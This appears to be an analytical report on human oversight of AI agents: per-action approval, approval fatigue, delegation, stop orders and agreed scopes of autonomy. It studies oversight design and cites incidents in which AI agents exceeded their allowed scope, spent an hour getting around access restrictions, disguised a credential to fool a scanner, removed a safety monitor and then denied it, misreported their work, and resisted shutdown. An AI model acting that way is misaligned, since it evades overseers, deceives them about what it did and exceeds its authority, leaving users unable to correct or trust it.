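The 89% is probably too high for harder cases. In the March report, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The report says that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to the check is "arguably a regression". *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the check on tasks that were deliberately vague about how far the agent could go. It found a miss rate well above 17%, particularly because the check didn't monitor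 some file edits.

On his weblog, Simon Willison (2026) accepted that people stop reading approval requests when an agent constantly makes them, but noted that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

Two smaller experiments from outside Anthropic found that people caught far more. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through one simulated day, in a session of about 11 minutes. In one group, 34 participants had to allow or deny each of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned tasks. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the tasks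 and allowed 94% of the actions the tasks required.

Their decisions varied a lot between actions. Thirty of the 34 allowed an unrequested phone call to the airport, which many people would consider helpful. Twelve allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old work timesheet, and seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt caught 45% of the unsafe requests and approved the other 55%.

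| Experiment | Bad requests each person saw | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 1 in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Yan described every action in plain language, whereas a developer may have to decipher a line of code. In both smaller experiments, reviewing was the participants' whole job, the task was short, and bad requests were common enough to keep them suspicious. Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding work done and met one bad request among many good ones. That is closer to how people use agents, so I expect a busy developer's catch rate to be nearer 13.6% than 60%, though real stakes could raise it considerably.

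### What people do with approval prompts at work

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures, up from 93% in its March report. A high approval rate doesn't prove that they are careless, because if only 1 request in 1,000 deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it thinks such a high rate suggests that many users approve by reflex. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse some requests.

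Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence of inattention. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without approval. Five per cent allowed any command. Another 43% had rules such as one allowing any Python program, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files too. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

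A company's policy can require approval of each action even though its developers have exempted most of the actions that could do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 incidents. In 80 of them, the agent had acted under automatic approval. The other common problem, in 31 reports, was a prompt that didn't tell the user enough. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Incident reports can't be used to measure how often approval works, because nobody files a report when a refusal prevents the damage.

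In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about seven types of action, such as reading secret files and running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved requests for at least one type without close review. The figure was almost as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. They may be relying on the code review to catch mistakes, but it would not show that a command had deleted a database.

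In one survey, developers who knew about the risks of agents weren't more careful about approving their actions. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The survey relied on developers' own accounts, and its sample wasn't meant to be representative.

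Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They found that people checked an action more carefully when the task was important or a mistake would be serious, and less carefully when they were short of time or trusted the agent. They warned designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a person who has allowed the same command 20 times may be tired. A tool that learned from those approvals to stop asking could permanently allow a command that the person had approved without paying attention.

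Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

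These percentages don't show that manual approval is more dangerous. They describe only flagged sessions, and 6.3% of a small number could be fewer accidents than 2.4% of a large one. Users also might choose to approve each step by hand only when the agent touches live infrastructure, where a mistake can do the most damage. If many users did this, manually approved sessions could contain more serious accidents even if approval prevented some.

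### Why people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many actions in a row. The underlying problem is much older than AI agents. Anthropic's testers seem to have experienced it, since their catch rate fell by more than two-thirds over a long session.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses the operators of automated industrial systems, whom designers leave to handle whatever the machines can't. One difficulty is staying vigilant. In a passage quoted in a 2020 summary, also titled *Ironies of automation*, Bainbridge cites studies from around 1950 which found that even highly motivated people can't keep paying effective attention to a source of information on which very little happens. The manager reading proposal 412 is in this position, and telling the manager to concentrate harder won't help much if motivation wasn't the problem.

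Bainbridge's other difficulty is that automation takes away the practice operators need to build skill. They have to step in when something unusual happens, which takes more understanding than routine work, and people develop that understanding by doing the work and seeing the results. A manager who used to clean the database by hand would know that service-contract customers rarely place orders. A successor who has only ever approved an agent's commands might read the harmful one carefully and still see nothing wrong with it.

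Mitchell and colleagues apply both points to AI agents. They add that the person approving an agent's actions is usually also its user, who must look for reasons to stop a job they want finished. They also warn of a feedback loop in which developers train later systems on people's responses, so careless approvals teach those systems that the actions were acceptable.

In 2010, psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought together research on complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it usually works, and automation bias, which means accepting its suggestions even when they are wrong. They explained both in terms of attention. Wu and colleagues summarise a related finding that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, as most developers are while waiting for an agent. The problem gets worse if the agent itself is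 misleading. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed.

Weak approval can also do harm by reassuring people other than the approver. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined rules that let governments use algorithms as long as a person oversees the decisions. He argued that if people can't provide that oversight, the rules reduce scrutiny of the algorithms without fixing their flaws. Similarly, a company that can report 600 approvals may see less need to keep backups or limit what the agent can delete.

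### Harm that no single request reveals

Even an attentive reviewer can approve 600 reasonable requests and end up with a bad result. Suppose that at action 90 the agent asks to move the contract customers' records to a temporary folder while it reorganises a table, and the manager approves because moving records is harmless. At action 480 the agent asks to empty that folder. The manager approves again, and the records are deleted, although neither request mentioned deleting a customer.

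Hossain and colleagues give an example of what they call a cumulative failure. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Partway through, hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know what went into the file several steps earlier.

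Actions that could each be safe on their own can add up to a failure, even without an attacker. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) gives the example of reading a secret, writing it to a public file and publishing the file.

More information helps, but it takes longer to read. Hossain and colleagues gave four groups of 20 volunteers the same 12 requests with different prompts:

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
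|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original restriction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to bring out the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance. With the full log, volunteers approved 36% of the unsafe requests whose harm came from the sequence of actions and 25% of those whose harm was visible in the request itself. In the hardest cases, which depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 whether or not the facts were rearranged.

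At 38.6 seconds per decision, the manager would need almost six and a half hours to review the database job, compared with under three hours at 16.3 seconds. The log would also be hundreds of steps long by the end, whereas the longest workflow in the experiment had 12 steps. And reading more for each decision would probably tire the manager sooner.

### What a catch rate means for a long job

A catch rate applies to one bad action, but the office manager cares about whether the whole job goes wrong. Suppose that a share *p* of the agent's actions deserve a veto, that the reviewer catches a share *c* of those, and that the job has *n* actions. The probability that at least one bad action gets through is

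1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*))ⁿ

The part inside the brackets, *p*(1 − *c*), is the chance that any given action is bad and the reviewer misses it. For the database job, *n* is 600. Nobody has measured *p* for a job like this, so the table tries three values:

| Share of actions that deserve a veto | No review | Reviewer catches 13.6% | Reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 5% | 0.6% |
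| 1 in 1,000 | 45% | 40% | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 45% |

At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a reviewer as attentive as Anthropic's testers would lower the risk from 45% to 40%. A reviewer who catches 90% would lower it to 6%, but the 90% is also an assumption, and none of the three experiments found people who came close to it. A reviewer who catches 45%, as volunteers did with Hossain and colleagues' ordinary prompt, would lower it to 28%.

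The average of 13.6% may overstate how many bad actions a reviewer catches on a job this long. If the manager catches 17% of bad actions among the first 50 actions and 5% after that, the risk falls only to 43%, because the first deletion comes around action 200, well after the catch rate has dropped.

The formula also assumes that bad actions occur independently, and in the database job they probably don't. An agent that misunderstands "old" will propose one wrong deletion after another. The manager then gets several chances to notice, and a single refusal can correct the misunderstanding and prevent the rest. But the manager's errors may be connected too, because someone who approved the first wrong deletion because it looked routine will probably think the same of the next ten.

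When an 80-hour rebuild is at stake, five hours of review saves time on average only if it lowers the risk by more than 6 percentage points. If 1 action in 1,000 is bad, a reviewer who catches 90% of bad actions lowers the risk by 39 points, while one who catches 13.6% lowers it by 5, too little to justify five hours. Inattentive review is usually quicker than that, however. Yan's participants spent about 8 seconds on each decision. At that pace the manager would finish in 80 minutes, and lowering the risk by 5 points would save more time than the review took.

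## What safety is lost when the AI decides when to ask

A catch rate measures how often people refuse a bad request they are shown. Under delegation, most of the agent's actions never reach a person, and the agent decides which ones do. The principal gives up a veto that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment, the chance to stop an irreversible step, ongoing knowledge of the work, and a reliable way to halt or redirect the agent.

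### A veto that works whatever the agent thinks

If every deletion needs approval, the agent has to ask the manager first, whatever its motives and however sure it is about what counts as "old". The manager may not spot the problem, but always sees the request. If the agent decides when to ask, it will ask only when it cares about the manager's answer and suspects it might be wrong.

The question-asking rule from Dong and colleagues has this weakness because it relies on the agent's own estimate of the chance that it has misread the instruction. In the database job, the agent had to ask whenever it put that chance above 1 in 480. Suppose it estimates 1 in 1,000 and deletes the records without asking. If agents with that much confidence are actually wrong 1 time in 20, the rule prevents none of those mistakes.

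Christiano anticipated this in a 2014 essay on Arbital about Arthur and Hugh. He advised that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh, even if Arthur correctly knows what Hugh wants. Hugh's answer then tells Arthur nothing new, but Arthur can't tell on its own whether its certainty is justified. If it is used to asking even when it is sure, it will also ask when it is sure but wrong.

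Suppose the agent must ask the manager before one deletion in ten, chosen at random, and a single misreading leads to 40 separate wrong deletions. The chance that the agent asks about at least one of them is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5%, but on average about nine wrong deletions will go through first. If the agent instead deletes all 40 records in one batch, there is only a 10% chance that it asks first. Occasional consultation is therefore much better at catching a repeated mistake than a single disastrous one, unless the agent must ask before every step that could be disastrous.

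Even with Christiano's advice, the check still depends partly on the agent. Arthur consults Hugh because it predicts that Hugh would rate consulting highly, so Arthur still has to care about Hugh's ratings. A permission setting in the database software would work even if Arthur didn't care about them.

Anthropic makes a similar point about the automated check in its coding agent, listing four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and go further than the user would approve, or it may misjudge what an action will affect. An attacker's hidden instructions may have redirected it, or it may have a goal of its own, which Anthropic says it doesn't currently see in practice. Blocking the action works in all four cases, so nobody has to know which one applies.

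The check doesn't use the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one might lead it to a bad decision. A human reviewer often relies on the agent's description of its next action, so a human veto can be less independent than it looks.

The best reply is that an outside veto adds little if the agent already asks good questions. Suppose its questions prevented 61% of wrong deletions, the share of gaps that Claude Opus 4.6 found when it could explore the database in Trinh and colleagues' experiment. If a reviewer then caught 13.6% of the rest, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, the review would prevent another 5% of the total. With an agent that never asked, the same reviewer would prevent 13.6%. A reviewer who caught 60%, the rate for Yan's participants, would prevent another 23% with the agent that asked and 60% with the one that didn't.

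These figures assume that the reviewer is as likely to catch a mistake the agent overlooked as any other mistake, which is probably optimistic. Still, they suggest the veto is worth about two and a half times as much with an agent that doesn't ask, and the manager may not know beforehand which kind of agent they have.

An independent check can also misjudge what the user has agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A request to "clean up" proposed code changes, for instance, doesn't mention overwriting a project's shared history. A reviewer from outside the manager's office could make the same mistake about "clear out".

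### The last moment before an irreversible step

Anthropic's log of incidents contains requests similar to the office manager's. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a code project). The agent found branches on a shared server whose names matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name from those running on a group of shared computers and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

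Anthropic adapted these examples to explain what its automated check should block, so they aren't evidence of how often such things happen. But they show how a vague request can lead to permanent damage. In both cases, the agent could have settled the matter with a short question. Instead, it fills a gap in the instruction with a plausible guess and acts on it in a way the user may not be able to reverse.

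One could reply that an aligned agent would be more careful with irreversible steps, as Cora is in Harms's stories. The manager could then answer only a few questions and still keep most of the protection that 600 approvals were supposed to give.

Letting the agent decide when to ask works if it knows which steps are irreversible. Anthropic's examples of honest mistakes include an agent that thinks a resource exists only for testing when other people are using it. That agent would think deleting the resource is harmless, so it wouldn't ask first even if it had a rule to ask before harmful steps. A person asked to approve the deletion might know that others use the resource.

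Some irreversible steps don't look destructive. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI tested it on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat app. The contest's instructions said to submit results publicly. The model spent an hour finding a way around restrictions that blocked outside access, then followed the contest's instructions instead of OpenAI's.

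OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other participants had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. The model had published a useful training method, so the contest probably benefited. If it had published customer records, closing the submission would not have made them private again.

### Knowing enough to stop the agent in time

Approving each action keeps the manager informed about the job. Even a bored manager who has clicked "allow" 199 times will probably know that the agent has finished counting records and is about to start deleting them. Under delegation, the manager can type "stop" at any time but may not learn of a reason to do so until it is too late.

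Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on September 20, 2026, an internal OpenAI research model that was supposed to train offline got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run.

In the database job, the agent makes its first deletion about 17 minutes after the start. An alert 15 minutes later would reach the manager at around action 380, when the agent had perhaps already made dozens of deletions. If the manager then took two and a half hours to respond, the agent would have finished the job more than two hours before the response.

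Some problems take much longer to discover. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI rated two incidents as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of safety tests for agents, describes how people become less able in practice to monitor, understand and correct agents as they give the agents more autonomy and more tools.

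A defender of delegation can answer that reading 600 commands is a poor way to understand a job. The manager might learn more from a good summary, and an aligned agent would mention the 300 customers under contract without waiting for someone to find them. OpenAI found that checking actions individually could fail to show where a long run was heading. In one case, its long-running model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When an automated scanner blocked its login credential, the model disguised the credential so the scanner wouldn't recognise it. The model described this openly in its comments to the user, so someone reading them could have noticed what the scanner missed.

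However, a summary only helps if it is accurate, and some recent models have not reliably described their own work. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it described its work to users. The article also cites The Wall Street Journal's report that the model did not always accurately disclose its actions in tests.

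OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its system card, the developer's description of a model's tests and risks, includes a smaller problem with reporting. According to a passage of the card that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. In the office manager's case, the agent might not mention that it couldn't check for service contracts.

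A false report can do more damage than a missing one. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed its own monitor on October 6, 2026, while copying code from another project, and then told the programmer that it hadn't. A programmer who believed the agent would have had no reason to stop it.

### A reason to resist the stop order

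Under per-action approval, the manager can stop the job by doing nothing. If the manager goes home after approving action 200, action 201 never happens. Under delegation, the agent keeps working unless someone orders it to stop and it obeys.

In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd explains why an instruction-following AI might not stop when told to. An AI whose main goal is to do what its principal says presumably should stop, but developers currently train models to fulfil the last instruction they received. An agent that cares most about clearing out a database can't succeed if someone first switches it off or gives it a different goal. A capable enough agent would therefore have a reason to prevent both, even if it had no interest in its own survival.

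Herd's first solution is to make accepting and following future commands the AI's main goal, and its current task secondary. This could be done with a standing instruction attached to every task. Obeying an order to stop deleting records would then serve the AI's main goal instead of threatening it. Herd adds that the AI might need careful instructions not to coerce its principal into giving it commands.

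This leads to a problem with shutdown. An AI can't follow future instructions after someone has switched it off, so it would now have a reason to stay on. Herd acknowledges that some people might be satisfied with an AI that does everything it is told except shut down, but he expects developers to want that option too. He therefore proposes ranking the AI's standing instructions:

1. Shut down if the principal says so, and perhaps also if the principal is missing or would probably want a shutdown.
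2. Stay open to the principal's future instructions.
3. Carry out the last instruction.

Herd says this "feels uncomfortably like a clumsy hack", though he thinks developers might try it because current language models can already handle several priorities fairly well.

The optional part of the first instruction needs a threshold for the probability that the principal would want a shutdown. If the threshold is low, the agent may switch itself off whenever the job becomes confusing. If it is high, the agent keeps working until it is nearly sure that the principal would object. In either case the agent estimates the probability itself, so it will carry on if it is wrongly certain about "old".

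The ranking also has to keep influencing the AI throughout a long job. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training them to remember kept the long-running model aligned for longer. But Herd is concerned that an AI that can reason about how to interpret its goals and remember its conclusions is in effect changing its own alignment. For example, an agent might decide that "stop" means "stop once the tables are tidy" and apply that interpretation to every later order to stop.

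One reader of Herd's essay suggested that the problem would be solved if the AI understood its principal better. If the AI does what people mean, not just what they say, every instruction includes an unstated request to stop if asked. The argument is convincing in ordinary cases. A manager who asks an agent for a clean database still wants it to stop if the manager has a change of mind.

Another reader pointed out that a person's wishes can have several reasonable but conflicting interpretations. Someone who keeps trying and failing to quit smoking could be said to want a cigarette or not to want one. Similarly, an agent that obeys "stop" only because it has worked out what the manager wants might decide that the manager gave this particular order in a moment of panic. Herd agreed that value alignment would solve the problem if developers got it right, but he thought getting it right would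 be far harder than using instruction-following AI to help work out value alignment.

Recent incidents provide more evidence of late stop orders than of agents disobeying them. In the September 20 case, the run ended once OpenAI stopped it. However, the survey of agent safety tests lists resistance to shutdown among the behaviours researchers have observed in leading models.

Requiring approval for each action would not fully protect against a determined agent either. OpenAI says its earlier models gave up and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the long-running model often kept looking for a way around it. Such an agent will stop when the manager goes home only if the approval system has no weakness that the agent can find overnight.

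### Misjudged permission or the wrong motive

An agent that exceeds its authority may not be intent-aligned, because it cares more about finishing the task than about what its principal wants. Or it may be trying to do what its principal wants but misjudge what it is allowed to do, like the assistant in Christiano's example that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. Better questions could help a well-meaning agent, but an agent with the wrong motive might know exactly what to ask and go ahead without asking.

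| Case | Evidence of misjudged permission | Evidence of the wrong motive |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting shared branches | "Old branches" was vague | None in Anthropic's account |
| Guessing which job to cancel | The user didn't name the job | None in Anthropic's account |
| Posting contest results publicly | Two sets of instructions conflicted | The model spent an hour getting around a restriction |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its scope | OpenAI's public comments don't rule it out | The model sometimes misreported its actions |
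| Removing a monitor | It happened while the agent was copying code | The agent denied it |

Misjudgement is the better explanation for Anthropic's two cases. Anthropic calls the agents overeager, meaning that they understood the user's goal and tried to help. An agent can mean well and still give too little weight to what its user would mind losing, as when it guesses which job to cancel even though a wrong guess could destroy a colleague's work.

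The conflicting instructions explain why OpenAI's model might have thought it should publish its results, but not why it spent an hour getting around the restriction. A block on outside access is good evidence that the principal doesn't want the model to have it. The model may have forgotten the instruction about Slack, but it could still see the block. This case therefore points more towards the wrong motive.

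The UK's AI Security Institute found more direct evidence in simulated cybersecurity tests of GPT-6 Astra. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway. It gave reasons such as that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Asking such an agent to judge its limits more accurately wouldn't help, because it has already recognised the limit and decided to disregard it.

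The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and said the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected its behaviour. If the model knew the targets weren't real, it may have been right to call the action harmless.

The evidence also conflicts on whether newer models are better at staying within their limits. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised simulated attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported the opposite trend when it launched GPT-6 Astra, in a test inspired by the July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. When given a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

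The same two models therefore rank in opposite orders on two tests of staying within scope. A model may have learned to avoid one kind of overreach and still be prone to another. Neither test is much help in predicting how an agent would handle a vague instruction to clear out customer records.

In the earlier of OpenAI's October incidents, on October 3, an agent told not to send messages on a workplace chat app took this as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. This looks like an absurdly literal reading of an instruction. The agent that removed its monitor and denied it is harder to excuse. About two weeks later, OpenAI was still trying to find out whether its models were overzealous about following instructions or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. An office manager, who can't study the model, has little chance of telling the difference during a job.

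Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model exceeded its authorised scope without checking back for further instructions. This may be partly a side effect of making agents more persistent. Jain said the model had improved on "laziness", which Mint describes as a tendency to slack off when a task becomes difficult. Stopping to ask can resemble giving up, since both leave the work unfinished, so training that discourages giving up might also discourage asking.

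OpenAI's responses address both interpretations. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to look for the cause of the model's problems and use training that rewards correct behaviour. This could improve an agent's judgement, its motives or both. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cut off internet access for its most capable models before it resumed training them. This limits the harm whatever the models are trying to do, provided they can't find a way around it.

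### Whether risk grows with the control people give up

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risk to people increases as users give up more control to an agent. They divide AI systems into five levels, from models whose output has no effect on how a program runs to models that write and run new code. They also consider how increasing autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety.

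They too worry that harmless-looking steps can add up to harm. They add that people can set limits only on what they foresee, while an autonomous agent can create processes outside those limits. The argument draws on earlier research and descriptions of AI products. It gives reasons to expect more risk but doesn't measure how much, because it doesn't compare accident rates at different levels of autonomy.

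Mitchell and colleagues object to agents that can write and run their own code beyond the constraints people have set, but not to all delegation. They accept that more autonomy can bring more help and efficiency, but they think agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of risks and benefits. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also opposes full autonomy but not autonomous AI in general. An agent that writes its own database commands would have the abilities of the highest level, but the manager could still approve each command before it ran. The five levels therefore don't determine how often a person should review an agent's actions.

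Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the value of human judgement with a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. A manager who sees only what the agent reports can still say "no" but has no other source to check those reports against.

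Herd or Harms could reply that giving up control needn't increase the risk, because an aligned agent would itself protect what the principal cares about. It would ask when unsure, avoid irreversible steps, report what mattered and stop when told. People approve many dangerous commands, so such an agent could well be safer than a careless one whose tired owner clicks "allow" 600 times.

This reply has a weakness because all these protections depend on the agent understanding its principal and caring about what the principal wants, so if either condition fails, the protections can fail together. An agent that misunderstands "old" sees no need to ask, treats the deletion as routine and reports that the job went well, so the manager has no reason to type "stop". Under per-action approval, the agent could delete those records only if the manager also overlooked the service contracts, and even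 a manager who misses most mistakes might catch that one.

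## Arrangements between approving every action and approving none

Several arrangements fall between 600 approvals and none. The office manager can approve a plan, approve only the actions that matter most, set limits before the work starts, or watch and step in if needed. A second AI model can also check each action in the manager's place. The table applies each arrangement to the database job, assuming as before that the agent's own work takes 50 minutes and each answer from the manager takes ten.

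| Arrangement | Who judges, and when | Who decides to consult a person | Cost | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The manager, before the changes begin | Whoever requires a plan | One ten-minute wait | A veto over mistakes that the plan reveals |
| Approval of consequential actions | The manager, before each one | Whoever defines "consequential" | One wait for each such action | The last chance to stop an irreversible step |
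| Limits agreed in advance | The manager sets them; the agent or its software applies them | The agent or the software, on reaching a limit | One exchange at the start | A way to stop the agent by doing nothing, if its authority expires |
| Watching and interrupting | The manager, during the work | The manager | 50 minutes of attention, but no waiting | Knowledge of the work |
| Automated approval | A second model, before each action it covers | The agent, or the software after repeated blocks | A little computing, and some false alarms | A veto separate from the agent's judgement |

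### Approving a plan

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans and 3% of single actions, which Anthropic sees as a sign that people examine plans more closely. But a plan contains many choices, and a user may reject it over any one of them.

Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual choices, and a plan contains 16 of them. If the objections are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. The whole gap could therefore arise even if the user reads plans no more carefully than commands. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different approach, and they lose little by refusing before the agent has done any work. The relevant measure for safety is the share of *harmful* plans that people reject, which can't be determined from the rejection rate for all plans.

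Plan approval still takes little time. One ten-minute wait adds 20% to the database job, and the manager has to read only one page. The timing matters, though, because the agent in Trinh and colleagues' experiment found far more of the gaps in its instructions once it could explore the database. The manager should therefore ask for the plan after the agent has read the tables but before its first deletion, about 17 minutes into the job. By then the agent has had a chance to find the service contracts.

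Some products show a plan without waiting for an answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a feature of GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, that presents a plan at the start so that users can change the model's course while it works. The work continues even if the manager is at lunch. When an agent does wait for approval, the manager approves only the plan, not the commands that follow. If the agent departs from the plan at action 300, nobody will find out unless it reports the change or another check detects it.

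### Asking only about consequential actions

If an agent must ask before consequential actions, someone has to decide which actions are consequential. Anthropic made most of that decision for Claude Code's manual mode. According to Anthropic, the agent can read and search files freely but asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. This rule is simple to enforce, but it sorts actions by type instead of consequence. Counting customer records and deleting them can both be done with shell commands, so the manager may have to approve both.

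Asking for approval only of irreversible actions would take far less time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents that outside developers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a 50-minute job of 600 actions would contain about five. Waiting for approval would lengthen the job by 5% if a manager answered each request in half a minute, and would double it if each answer took ten minutes.

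That 0.8% is an average across very different work, and a job that consists of deleting records would probably have a higher share of irreversible actions. Claude classified each action from its context, which doesn't always show whether a mistake can be undone. Deleting a table, for example, is reversible if the company has a good backup, but not if the backup is on the same storage volume, as it was at PocketOS.

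Cutting 600 requests to five doesn't guarantee that the manager will read them, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. But a good filter raises the share of requests that should be refused, which may keep the manager more alert.

If the agent applies the definition, it can misunderstand "old" and fail to show the manager a deletion that the manager needed to see. A database setting that holds every permanent deletion for approval avoids this, but the manager must then also approve the deletion of harmless duplicates.

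### Limits agreed in advance

OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* linked delegation to limits. It defined agentic systems partly as ones that a reasonable user could trust, in certain defined circumstances, to pursue complex goals reliably on their own. In September 2025, OpenAI added a rule about how an agent and its user should agree on those circumstances.

The rule is in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave. It accepts that confirming every step would often be impractical. Instead, the agent and the user must share an understanding of the agent's "scope of autonomy", which covers three things:

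- the sub-goals the agent may pursue;
- the side effects the user accepts, such as spending money or using private data;
- the points at which the agent must pause for clarification or approval.

Sometimes a product setting determines these terms, as when a user turns on automatic code changes. For a larger task, the agent may propose them. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to arrange a business trip to London. The assistant lists the bookings it intends to make, suggests a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and waits for the user to agree. In another example, similar to the database job, a user wants old promotional emails deleted. The assistant offers to archive them instead, so that the user can recover any it removes by mistake.

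The agent may not go beyond the agreed scope, even if that seems to be in the user's interest. It must explain the problem and ask. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that the user must confirm trivial actions, because people may get into the habit of confirming everything. Any agents it delegates work to must keep to the same limits and obey an order to stop.

Every scope must also include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope. This restores a useful feature of per-action approval, since the agent will eventually stop if a manager goes home and does nothing. The timer would have to be short for the database job, because the agent could finish all 600 actions within an hour.

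OpenAI recommends recording the scope in a structured form that software can enforce, with entries such as the permitted tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost. Software can easily stop an agent at 6 p.m. or block its access to the permanent deletion tool, but a limit such as "pause if any of these customers still matter to us" is harder to enforce and is left to the agent's judgement.

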